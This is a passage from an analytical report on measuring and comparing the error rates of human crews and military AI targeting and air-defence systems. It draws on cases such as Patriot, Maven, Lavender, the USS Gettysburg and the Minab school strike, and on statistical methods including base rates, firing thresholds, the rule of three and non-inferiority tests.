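The crew can also make the same mistakes as the computer without simply copying it. Suppose 30 of the computer's 50 mistakes involve friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and the missing replies mislead the crew too. The crew then fires at all 30, and at about one of the other 20, even though it checked every recommendation.

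| What the crew does | Harmless aircraft shot down (of 1,000) | Attackers missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the computer | 100 | 100 |
| Checks everything, with independent errors | 5 | 145 |
| Checks everything, but 30 harmless aircraft fool both | 31 | 145 |
| Accepts 80% of recommendations unread | 41 | 69 |
| Accepts every recommendation | 50 | 50 |
| Dismisses 40% of recommendations unread | 3 | 487 |

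The figures are invented, but every row after the first uses the same computer, with the same error rates.

Improving the computer can also change how the crew behaves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people copied more errors from automation that was always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose the crew had been accepting 40% of recommendations unread, so that the team shot down 23 harmless aircraft. An update then halves the computer's wrong recommendations to 25, and the crew is so impressed that it starts accepting every recommendation unread. The team now shoots down 25 harmless aircraft.

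### Experiments with imperfect aids

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it, or overlooking what the machine has not flagged. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. The same person can show both, depending on what they have seen the machine do.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decide whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions of it. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

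A team's error rate may therefore change after a well-publicised mistake, even if the software stays the same. The result also weakens the case for relying on explanations to keep operators alert, because an explanation can make them more likely to accept a poor system's output.

Asking people how much they trust a machine is a poor substitute for watching them use it. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) describes experiments with nearly 275 students. Participants rated automated aids above human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aids' advice, and tended to rely on themselves instead.

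Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid closer to a real weapon sight. A soldier points the device at someone, and if that person is a friendly soldier with a working transponder, the transponder replies. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The half who knew how reliable it was adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than the others.

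That remedy is easy, but it requires the military to know how reliable the aid is where soldiers are using it. An "unknown" reading is strong evidence of an enemy when every friendly transponder works, but much weaker when a third of them have flat batteries. Reliability measured at the factory may not hold after a month in the field.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues looked for both tendencies in future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with ten or seven seconds for each.

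The cadets gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had some university education.

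| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. The difference in automation bias is too large to be due to chance. The percentages in the second and third rows are easy to misread.

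This analysis covers only the five easier rounds, in which the cadets judged 1,180 aircraft, about 44% of them with AI advice. That is roughly 520 judgments, so the 516 in the table seem to be nearly all those made with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 3.9% is therefore much lower than the share of wrong advice that cadets followed. The last row is a better guide to that share because it comes from a statistical model limited to rounds in which the AI was wrong.

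More seriously, the 44.4% may greatly overstate how often cadets overruled correct advice. If the 516 include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, then a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. Judging by their practice scores, most cadets' first answers were probably right, so many rounds could be miscounted this way. In that case, the finding that aversion was much more common than bias may not hold.

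The public also scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The cadets could do the task, so they had better reason to trust themselves. The gap between the groups remained after the model controlled for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets answered three years later, after many more people had seen chatbots make things up. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains the difference, but accept that they haven't proved it.

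The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). That is reasonable if the description is true, but in the experiment it did not indicate which adviser was more accurate, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both kinds. The Patriot crews of 2003 also based their trust on what they had been told about the system, in training that ignored known faults in its software.

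The experiment measured only one form of automation bias, following bad advice. It couldn't measure the other form, failing to notice a target that the machine has not flagged, because participants always answered before they saw the advice. Real operators often see the machine's label first, which gives them less chance to form their own view. Requiring operators to give a first answer before they see the label might reduce copying, but it would take more time.

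Kahn and colleagues also present the Vincennes shootdown as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected its output. That overstates what Aegis did, since it did not label the plane an airliner. Misreading data on a poor display and overruling good advice are different failures that need different remedies.

### Maven, DASH and the same task for both

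Few published figures compare people and targeting software on the same task. The best known are for Maven, a US programme that began by using computer vision to find objects in drone video and grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform for planning strikes. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow.

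This is the reverse of the flash-card comparison, in which software scored far above the gunners' pass mark. Software does well on clean pictures, but snow changes the outline and contrast it has learned to recognize. Both results are old for this technology, so a military deciding in late 2026 would need to repeat the test with current software.

The Maven figures provide a human baseline, but only for recognising a tank. They don't include how often people or software mistook a tractor for a tank, so they are of little use for estimating wrongful engagements. Recognising a tank also doesn't establish whether it is a wreck or its crew is surrendering.

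Manson also reported that one targeting officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The team may make fewer errors if the officer uses the time saved to check doubtful cases, but each target gets less attention if the officer uses it to approve more of them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

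The US Air Force compared people and software on planning in its 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. Participants had to work out how to respond to a battlefield problem, for example by choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a target. In one trial the software produced ten plans within seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude said afterwards that the software's plans weren't necessarily all workable. A plan is useless, for example, if it relies on a sensor that can't see through that day's cloud.

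In another trial, the Air Force judged 97% of the best system's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans by people, who had about 19 minutes. These figures give DASH a human baseline, but the comparison favors the software because it uses the best of several systems and the people's overall result. Comparing the best system with the best team would have been fairer.

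DASH is also further from a decision to kill than the Maven test is, because the planners started with a target that someone else had already identified as hostile. A plan to bomb a school could score as viable and tactically valid if the scenario described the school as a headquarters.

### A vehicle near Barisha, and strikes in Somalia

An operation in Syria in 2019 illustrates the difference between detecting something and identifying it. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander ordered an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men. The third, Barakat,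 lost his right arm.

This would count as a success in a test of detection, because there was a vehicle. If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the mistake was a person's judgment that they were a threat. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Yet without Maven, the commander would probably not have known about the vehicle and could not have attacked it. A better detector gives people more objects to judge, and so more chances to judge wrongly, even if their error rate stays the same.

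Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made US targeting more accurate or less harmful. Shabibi's article, produced with the civilian harm monitor Airwars, compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

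Much of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes, but strikes also became more harmful on average. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

The period before Maven provides a rough human baseline, which most operational cases lack. But shortly before Maven was introduced, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules could explain the whole increase, and Maven might have prevented a larger one. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare assisted and unassisted strikes under the same rules.

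### Lavender's 10%

The most quoted error rate for any military AI comes from Gaza. In *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine used interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to report that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then approved its wider use.

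The 10% is the share of flagged people who did not belong to the group. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been on it by mistake. The share of Gaza's civilians whom the system flagged would be much lower, and the 10% does not measure how many militants the system missed. The 10% also depends on the score at which the army chose to treat someone as a militant. Lowering that score would lengthen the list and probably increase the share of people on it by mistake.

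The 10% is also different from the rate of wrongful attacks. Officers could lower that rate by removing names before a strike, and the 10% excludes family members who could be killed by a bomb aimed at a real militant's home. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. A check like that would catch the error if the system had linked a militant's phone to his sister, but it would miss a civilian man with a militant's name, so most errors in the list could get through.

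The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the results reflected the confidence level that commanders had agreed to accept. That would shift responsibility from hurried operators to the people who set the threshold, but the list would contain the same errors.

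No one has published an error rate for people doing the same task as Lavender. The check of Lavender's sample treated the staff's judgments as correct, so it could not reveal their own mistakes. To measure human error, the army would have needed a separate team to check, in the same way, a list that officers had compiled without the system. Those officers might have been wrong about 5% of names or 20%. Their list would also have been much shorter, so it might have included fewer civilians even with a higher error rate.

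### The Gettysburg and its missing replies

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken it for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that was attacking the carrier and its escorts. Both airmen ejected and survived. The cruiser fired at a second F/A-18 about a minute later, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

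TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently during the voyage, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

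These faults resemble the broken transponders in the worked example. The crew should have been able to check several sources of information against one another, but the sources were failing at the same time. If the watch had known about the IFF fault, a missing reply would have been almost no evidence of a missile.

The Navy still blamed the captain, and its investigators found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. Crew members failed to follow procedures and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's mission. Its crew had little opportunity to learn what the carrier's returning aircraft would look like on their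 screens.

A fully automatic system connected to the same faulty IFF might have fired too. It would not have been tired, or surprised by an early Houthi attack, but it would have needed a way to register the shouted calls to stop. According to a Navy officer, the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. A test of people on this task therefore has to include faulty equipment and record whether the crew knew about the fault.

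Like the earlier shootdowns, this one alone is not enough to establish an error rate. But people decided to fire, so it belongs with the Vincennes shootdown in the record for crews using Aegis.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. UN-appointed investigators counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes that day, 22 of them in another town, which leaves at least 156 in Minab. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target.

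Some of the facts are well supported. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews, and found that at least one American missile hit the school. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a visible play area by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school also had a website.

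AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN investigators concluded the building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base. This is consistent with the building having been misidentified. The US government has rejected the investigators' report, and has neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's own findings.

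The best-supported explanation is stale data. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that outdated targeting information may have been to blame. In July, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for the sake of speed. They said this contributed directly to the strike.

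If they are right, the software at Minab gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Such a team resembles the crew that dismisses recommendations unread, except that the advice it disregarded was to wait. A human check helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on a warning. A target list with hundreds of old entries might produce so many alerts that staff come to treat them as routine.

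The role of AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. The Minab target therefore probably passed through the platform at some stage, but that doesn't mean an algorithm picked the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people and outdated information. A reviewer with an old file would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military, unless someone compared recent satellite images with earlier ones.

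The division "humans, not AI" is too neat, because software can contribute to a mistake without making a wrong recommendation. Semafor also reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and at that speed an old record can move towards a strike faster than anyone can recheck it. Designers could have made the platform refuse any target whose images were more than a year old until an analyst had looked at new ones. Somebody decides before the war starts whether the software will show an alert that people can dismiss or impose a block that they can't.

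Staffing may matter in the same way. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably did work that software now does better, but some might have known that a compound had changed. The comparison predates the Iran war and can't show how many people reviewed the Minab target, but it is a reason to count reviewers and the minutes each one had when measuring a team.

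Stale data can lead to mistaken strikes whether or not the targeting uses AI. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office, and that its maps and databases did not show the embassy at its current address.

A human baseline for Minab would be the share of targets on a list compiled without AI that were out of date when the attack came, and the share of those outdated targets that reviewers caught in time. The United States struck thousands of targets in Iran within a short period. Checking a random sample of them against images from the week of the strike would show whether Minab was a rare failure or one of many, noticed because of how many children it killed. Investigators would also need to know who or what proposed each target,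 how old the evidence was, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them.

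## Putting human and machine errors on one scale

A check of the targets that the United States struck in Iran would give a number of mistakes. To turn that number into an error rate, someone has to divide it by the exposure, which can usually be measured in more than one way. For the Patriot in 2003, the choice of measure changes the rate by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Three error rates for the Patriot

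US Patriot units had 11 engagements during the main fighting in Iraq and shot down two friendly aircraft, which gives the 18% that Hawley reported. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that war, so the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board pointed to a third possible denominator, the number of times a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. It put this number "in the millions" because the coalition had about 60 units, which would have made about 2.5 million observations if each had observed every flight once.

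| Denominator | Rate of friendly aircraft shot down | 95% interval | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% | The chance that the target is friendly when a Patriot fires |
| 41,000 flights | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 | The risk to an aircraft on one flight |
| About 2.5 million observations | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 | The chance that a unit shoots down a friendly aircraft it observes |

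The 95% intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the data. They are wide because there were only two shootdowns.

An officer who has just heard that a battery has fired would want the 18%. An air commander estimating losses would want the rate per flight, but that rate includes many flights that never came near a Patriot, so it understates the risk to those that did. The rate per observation is closest to what a test on recorded radar tracks would measure, so it is the rate to compare with a crew's error rate. It is also the least certain, because the board gave only its order of magnitude.

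The Vincennes shootdown is one error by a human crew. To calculate a human error rate on the same scale, someone would also have to count the harmless aircraft, such as airliners, that other Aegis crews tracked without firing.

The 10% of US troops who admitted mistreating civilians or their property in Iraq fits none of the three scales, because its denominator is the number of troops surveyed. The same survey result is compatible with very different rates per encounter. If each of those troops did it once and everyone surveyed had dealt with 1,000 civilians, the rate would be one act in 10,000 encounters. If they each did it five times and everyone surveyed had dealt with only 200 civilians, it would be one in 400.

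Air strikes are similarly hard to compare because one strike may involve several decisions. If a crew identifies each building correctly 95% of the time and each strike hits four buildings, about 19% of its strikes will include a wrong building, assuming independent errors. A machine that misidentifies 5% of buildings is no better than this crew, but it would look almost four times as good if its manufacturer compared its 5% error rate per building with the crew's 19% per strike.

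### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 2003, and there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. When real targets are this rare, even a very low rate of false classifications can make a large share of engagements wrongful.

Suppose an air force requires friendly aircraft to make up less than 1% of engagements. If Patriot engages nine missiles and *f* friendly aircraft, then *f* ÷ (*f* + 9) must be below 0.01, so *f* must be below one-eleventh of an aircraft. Over 41,000 flights, that allows about two false classifications per million flights. The actual rate was about 49 per million, 22 times the limit. Software that correctly left 99.9% of friendly flights alone would still have shot down 41 aircraft, and more than four in five of its engagements would have been wrongful.

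The 18% therefore depends on how many missiles Iraq fired as well as on the Patriot. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all while shooting down the same two aircraft, the figure would have been 0.2% with no improvement in the software. A trial with unrealistically many missiles would understate a weapon's error rate in the same way.

Doctors who screen for cancer face similar odds. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. It flagged 6.5% of them, and about six in seven of those flagged did not have cancer. That can be acceptable in screening because a flagged woman gets further tests before anyone treats her, whereas a weapon in automatic mode fires without further checks.

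### How much worse is a missed threat?

The rarity of threats also affects the choice between a crew and a machine that make different kinds of error. Suppose ten of 1,000 radar contacts are threats. The crew misses 10% of the threats and wrongly engages 5% of the harmless contacts. The machine misses 5% and wrongly engages 10%.

| Average result per 1,000 contacts | Crew | Machine |
|---|---|---|
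| Threats missed (of 10) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless contacts engaged (of 990) | 49.5 | 99 |

The machine stops 0.5 more threats than the human but wrongly engages 49.5 more harmless contacts, or 99 for each extra threat stopped. It is the better choice only if a missed threat is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful engagement.

If 100 of the 1,000 contacts were threats, the same calculation would give nine instead of 99. With 500 threats, it would give one, so the machine would be the better choice if a missed threat were even slightly worse than a wrongful engagement. The result changes because the proportion of threats changes, while the skill of the crew and of the machine stays the same.

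A single accuracy score hides this. In a test with 500 threats and 500 harmless contacts, the crew and the machine would each be right 92.5% of the time. With only ten threats among the 1,000 contacts, the crew would score about 95% and the machine 90%, but a crew that never fired would score 99%. Testers therefore need to report the share of contacts that were threats along with the two error rates.

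No test can determine how much worse a missed threat is than a mistaken attack. The answer also varies, because a missile heading for a crowded barracks matters more than one heading for empty desert, and shooting down an airliner is far worse than shooting down a friendly drone. A commander can choose between human and machine without answering this question only when one of them makes fewer errors of both kinds.

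### Setting the threshold for firing

The score a contact must reach before the weapon fires should also depend on how much worse a missed threat is than a wrongful engagement. Suppose the score is a reliable probability *p* that the contact is a threat, and a missed threat is *k* times as harmful as a wrongful engagement. The expected harm from holding fire is *p* times the harm of a missed threat, and the expected harm from firing is (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrongful engagement. Firing therefore does less expected harm when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

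If a wrongful engagement and a missed threat are equally bad, the weapon should fire at anything with more than a 50% chance of being a threat. If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a wrongful engagement, that threshold falls to 1%. If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a missed threat, it rises to 90%.

The crew and the machine in the example might be equally good at telling threats from harmless contacts and differ only in how readily they fire. To find out, testers could raise the machine's threshold for firing until it wrongly engaged 5% of harmless contacts, as the crew does, then count the threats it missed. The crew misses 10%, so the machine would be better if it missed 8% and worse if it missed 15%. A manufacturer that chose the threshold after seeing the results could pick the one that made its product look best, so the military should set the threshold before the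 test.

A threshold that works in tests may also fail in use. Kelly and colleagues set their software's threshold using mammograms from 2016, then ran the software at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect any patient's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The software was still about as good at ranking women with cancer above women without it, but the threshold no longer suited the images. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the share of women the software flagged fell to 6.7% and 10%.

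In the older data, the software also flagged a larger share of images from a newer scanner (10.9%) than from an older model by the same manufacturer (6.3%). A new radar or camera might shift a weapon's scores in the same way, and the military might notice only after the weapon had fired too often.

### The rule of three

If errors are rare, a test may produce none. A test with no errors limits how high the error rate is likely to be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

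Let *r* be the chance that a machine makes an error in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any *r* that would give an error-free run less than a 5% chance, so they find the upper limit on *r* by setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is about −*r*, so the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide for small medical trials, gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

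After 100 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%. To show that a machine shoots down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, testers would need about 61,500 flights without an error, or 45 days of flying at the pace of the 2003 war. They would need about 97,000 flights if the machine made one error and about 129,000 if it made two. To show that it meets the stricter standard of two false classifications per million flights, they would need about 1.35 million flights without an error.

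Even 61,500 error-free flights would not prove that the new machine was better than the Patriots of 2003. The Patriots' estimated error rate of one in 20,500 is based on two events, and the true rate could have been as low as one in 170,000.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for driverless cars. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They could treat the human rate as known because Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year.

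The rule applies only to independent trials. If testers record 615 approaches and replay each one 100 times with small changes, they have 61,500 results but only 615 different situations. If a fault depends on the situation and never appears in the replays, testers can conclude only that its rate is probably below one in 205.

The rule applies to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. If only 600 of the 61,500 flights took place under heavy jamming, the error rate under jamming could still be one in 200. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies when a weapon's operators report no wrongful engagements but never visit the places it hit.

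### Telling 5% from 10%

Testers need far fewer trials when errors are common. Suppose the true rates of wrongful engagement are 5% for one side and 10% for the other, as in the example above. The usual formula for the number of trials on each side is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

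Small differences and rare errors both quickly raise the number of trials needed. Telling a 4% error rate from a 5% one takes about 6,700 trials a side, and telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700. These trials all involve harmless contacts, so testers need a separate set of threats to compare misses. If only ten contacts in 1,000 were threats, testers would have to show each side 43,000 contacts to include 430 threats. They could instead include a higher share of threats than a real crew would meet, but then the crew would come to expect threats and fire more readily.

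Trials judged by the same crew are also not independent of each other. If 5% of the variation in errors comes from lasting differences between crews, the standard formula for grouped data shows that ten crews can never provide more information than 200 independent trials, however many recordings each crew judges. The specification for the air defence computer earlier in this report assigned ten crews to each group, which would be too few to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. With 30 recordings per crew, the testers would need about 35 crews per group.

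Testers need fewer recordings if they test the crew and the machine on the same ones and count only those that one got right and the other got wrong. If the crew also misidentified every harmless aircraft that the machine misidentified, about 150 recordings would be enough to show that the machine's 5% error rate was better than the crew's 10%. If their errors were unrelated, the testers would still need about 440.

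### Showing that a machine is no worse

A military may want a machine that is only about as accurate as its crews, because the machine is faster or keeps people out of danger. A small test that finds no significant difference can't establish that the machine is that accurate. If a crew made two errors in 40 trials and the machine made four, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the machine's true error rate could also be 16 percentage points higher than the crew's.

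A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the military sets a margin, which is the most by which the machine's error rate may exceed the crew's. Afterwards the testers calculate a confidence interval for the difference, and the machine passes only if the whole interval is below the margin. If the crew and the machine both had a true error rate of 5% and the margin was one percentage point, the test would need about 7,500 trials of each to have an 80% chance of passing the machine.

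Kelly and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points. Their software found 54.1% of cancers, clearly better than the first human reader's 43.7%. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with the reader's 95.2%, which was slightly worse but well within the margin. The software wrongly flagged about nine more women in every 1,000 without cancer than the reader did.

The same margin would be far too wide for the Patriot, because five percentage points of 41,000 flights is 2,050 friendly aircraft. When harmless contacts greatly outnumber threats, the military should first decide how many extra wrongful engagements it could accept, then set the margin from that number.

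Even a large trial can leave a wide range of possible differences between two error rates if the errors are rare. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Doctors later found cancers between screening rounds in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The trial established non-inferiority, but the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more.

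Repeated non-inferiority tests can also let performance decline gradually. If each new version of a weapon may be one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth update could pass every test and still be five points worse than the crews the weapon originally replaced. Comparing every version with the original human baseline would prevent this.

### The same cases, information and time

None of these calculations can make a comparison fair if the test gives one side an easier task. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked how the developers of 101 AI benchmarks, mostly tests of how well models understand images, had measured human performance. The developers reported a human baseline for only 49 of the benchmarks. Of those 49, they stated a time limit for the human participants in one and the resolution of the participants' screens in one.

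Those omissions would make a weapons test almost meaningless. A gunner who identifies 80% of vehicles from a two-second glimpse on a small display might identify 95% with a minute and a better screen. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard, calls on developers to report how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. A human baseline is not feasible for a missile that arrives before anyone can react, so the sensible comparator in that case is another machine.

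Giving both sides the same information can mean showing the crew and the machine identical radar data, to find out which judges that data better. It can also mean giving each side everything it would have in the field, including the crew's radio and telephone, to find out which the military should use. A machine that does better with identical data may do worse than a crew that can call an air traffic controller. Both tests are useful, as long as nobody uses the result of one to answer the question posed by the other.

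The crew and the machine should likewise have the same deadline, not the same amount of thinking time. If the missile will hit in 60 seconds, the machine may answer in one second and the crew in 50 without either having an unfair advantage. The machine should also be free to wait for more data if that would help.

Before testing a weapon, testers should publish a protocol that sets the threshold, the margin, the number of trials and the rule for deciding which errors count. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which combines recommendations for AI testing, includes registering the protocol in advance.

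### Targets nobody fired at

Records of real operations are less artificial than tests, but they rarely show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, a crew might watch a lorry, decide it is harmless and let it go, when the machine, given the same video, would have fired. Unless someone learned what was in the lorry, nobody can tell whether the crew or the machine was right.

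Leaving such cases out would distort the comparison, because they are often the hardest. Kelly and colleagues had a way round this. They followed the women for 39 months, so they could count cancers that doctors found after the original readers had cleared the mammogram. If they had counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the software would have appeared to detect 91.3% of them. With the later cancers included, it detected 54.1%. (Some of the later cancers may not have been visible, or even present, at the first screening.)

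A military could do something similar by following a random sample of the vehicles its crews let go, but it will often lack the drones or lose the vehicle in a town. Errors in air defence are easier to check, since flight plans usually identify friendly aircraft afterwards and a missile that gets through leaves a crater. For ground targets, testers could report the result twice, first counting every unresolved case as a threat and then counting them all as harmless. If the machine does better under both assumptions, the unresolved cases don't affect the conclusion.

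In a simulation, the testers know the correct answer in every case, but neither the crew nor the machine is in real combat. The crew knows it is safe, which may make it calmer than in combat or less careful. The machine may do unusually well if its developers trained it on images from the same simulator, because it will have learned how that simulator draws a tank. A replay also can't show how an enemy would react to the machine's first shot. Testers can check some of this by staging some of the simulated cases outdoors with real vehicles. If the machine's advantage over the crew shrinks in those trials, they should expect it to shrink further in a war.

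### The driverless-car benchmark

The most developed comparison of people and machines in a dangerous task outside medicine is for driverless taxis. Waymo publishes its results and method. By June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Per million miles, they had 0.01 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

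The company takes its human figures from the counties where its taxis operate, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for less serious injuries, because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

The choice of unit can double an error rate. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the combined rate of one crash in 200 miles. Comparing a machine's wrongful attacks per weapon with a human unit's wrongful attacks per mission would be the same mistake.

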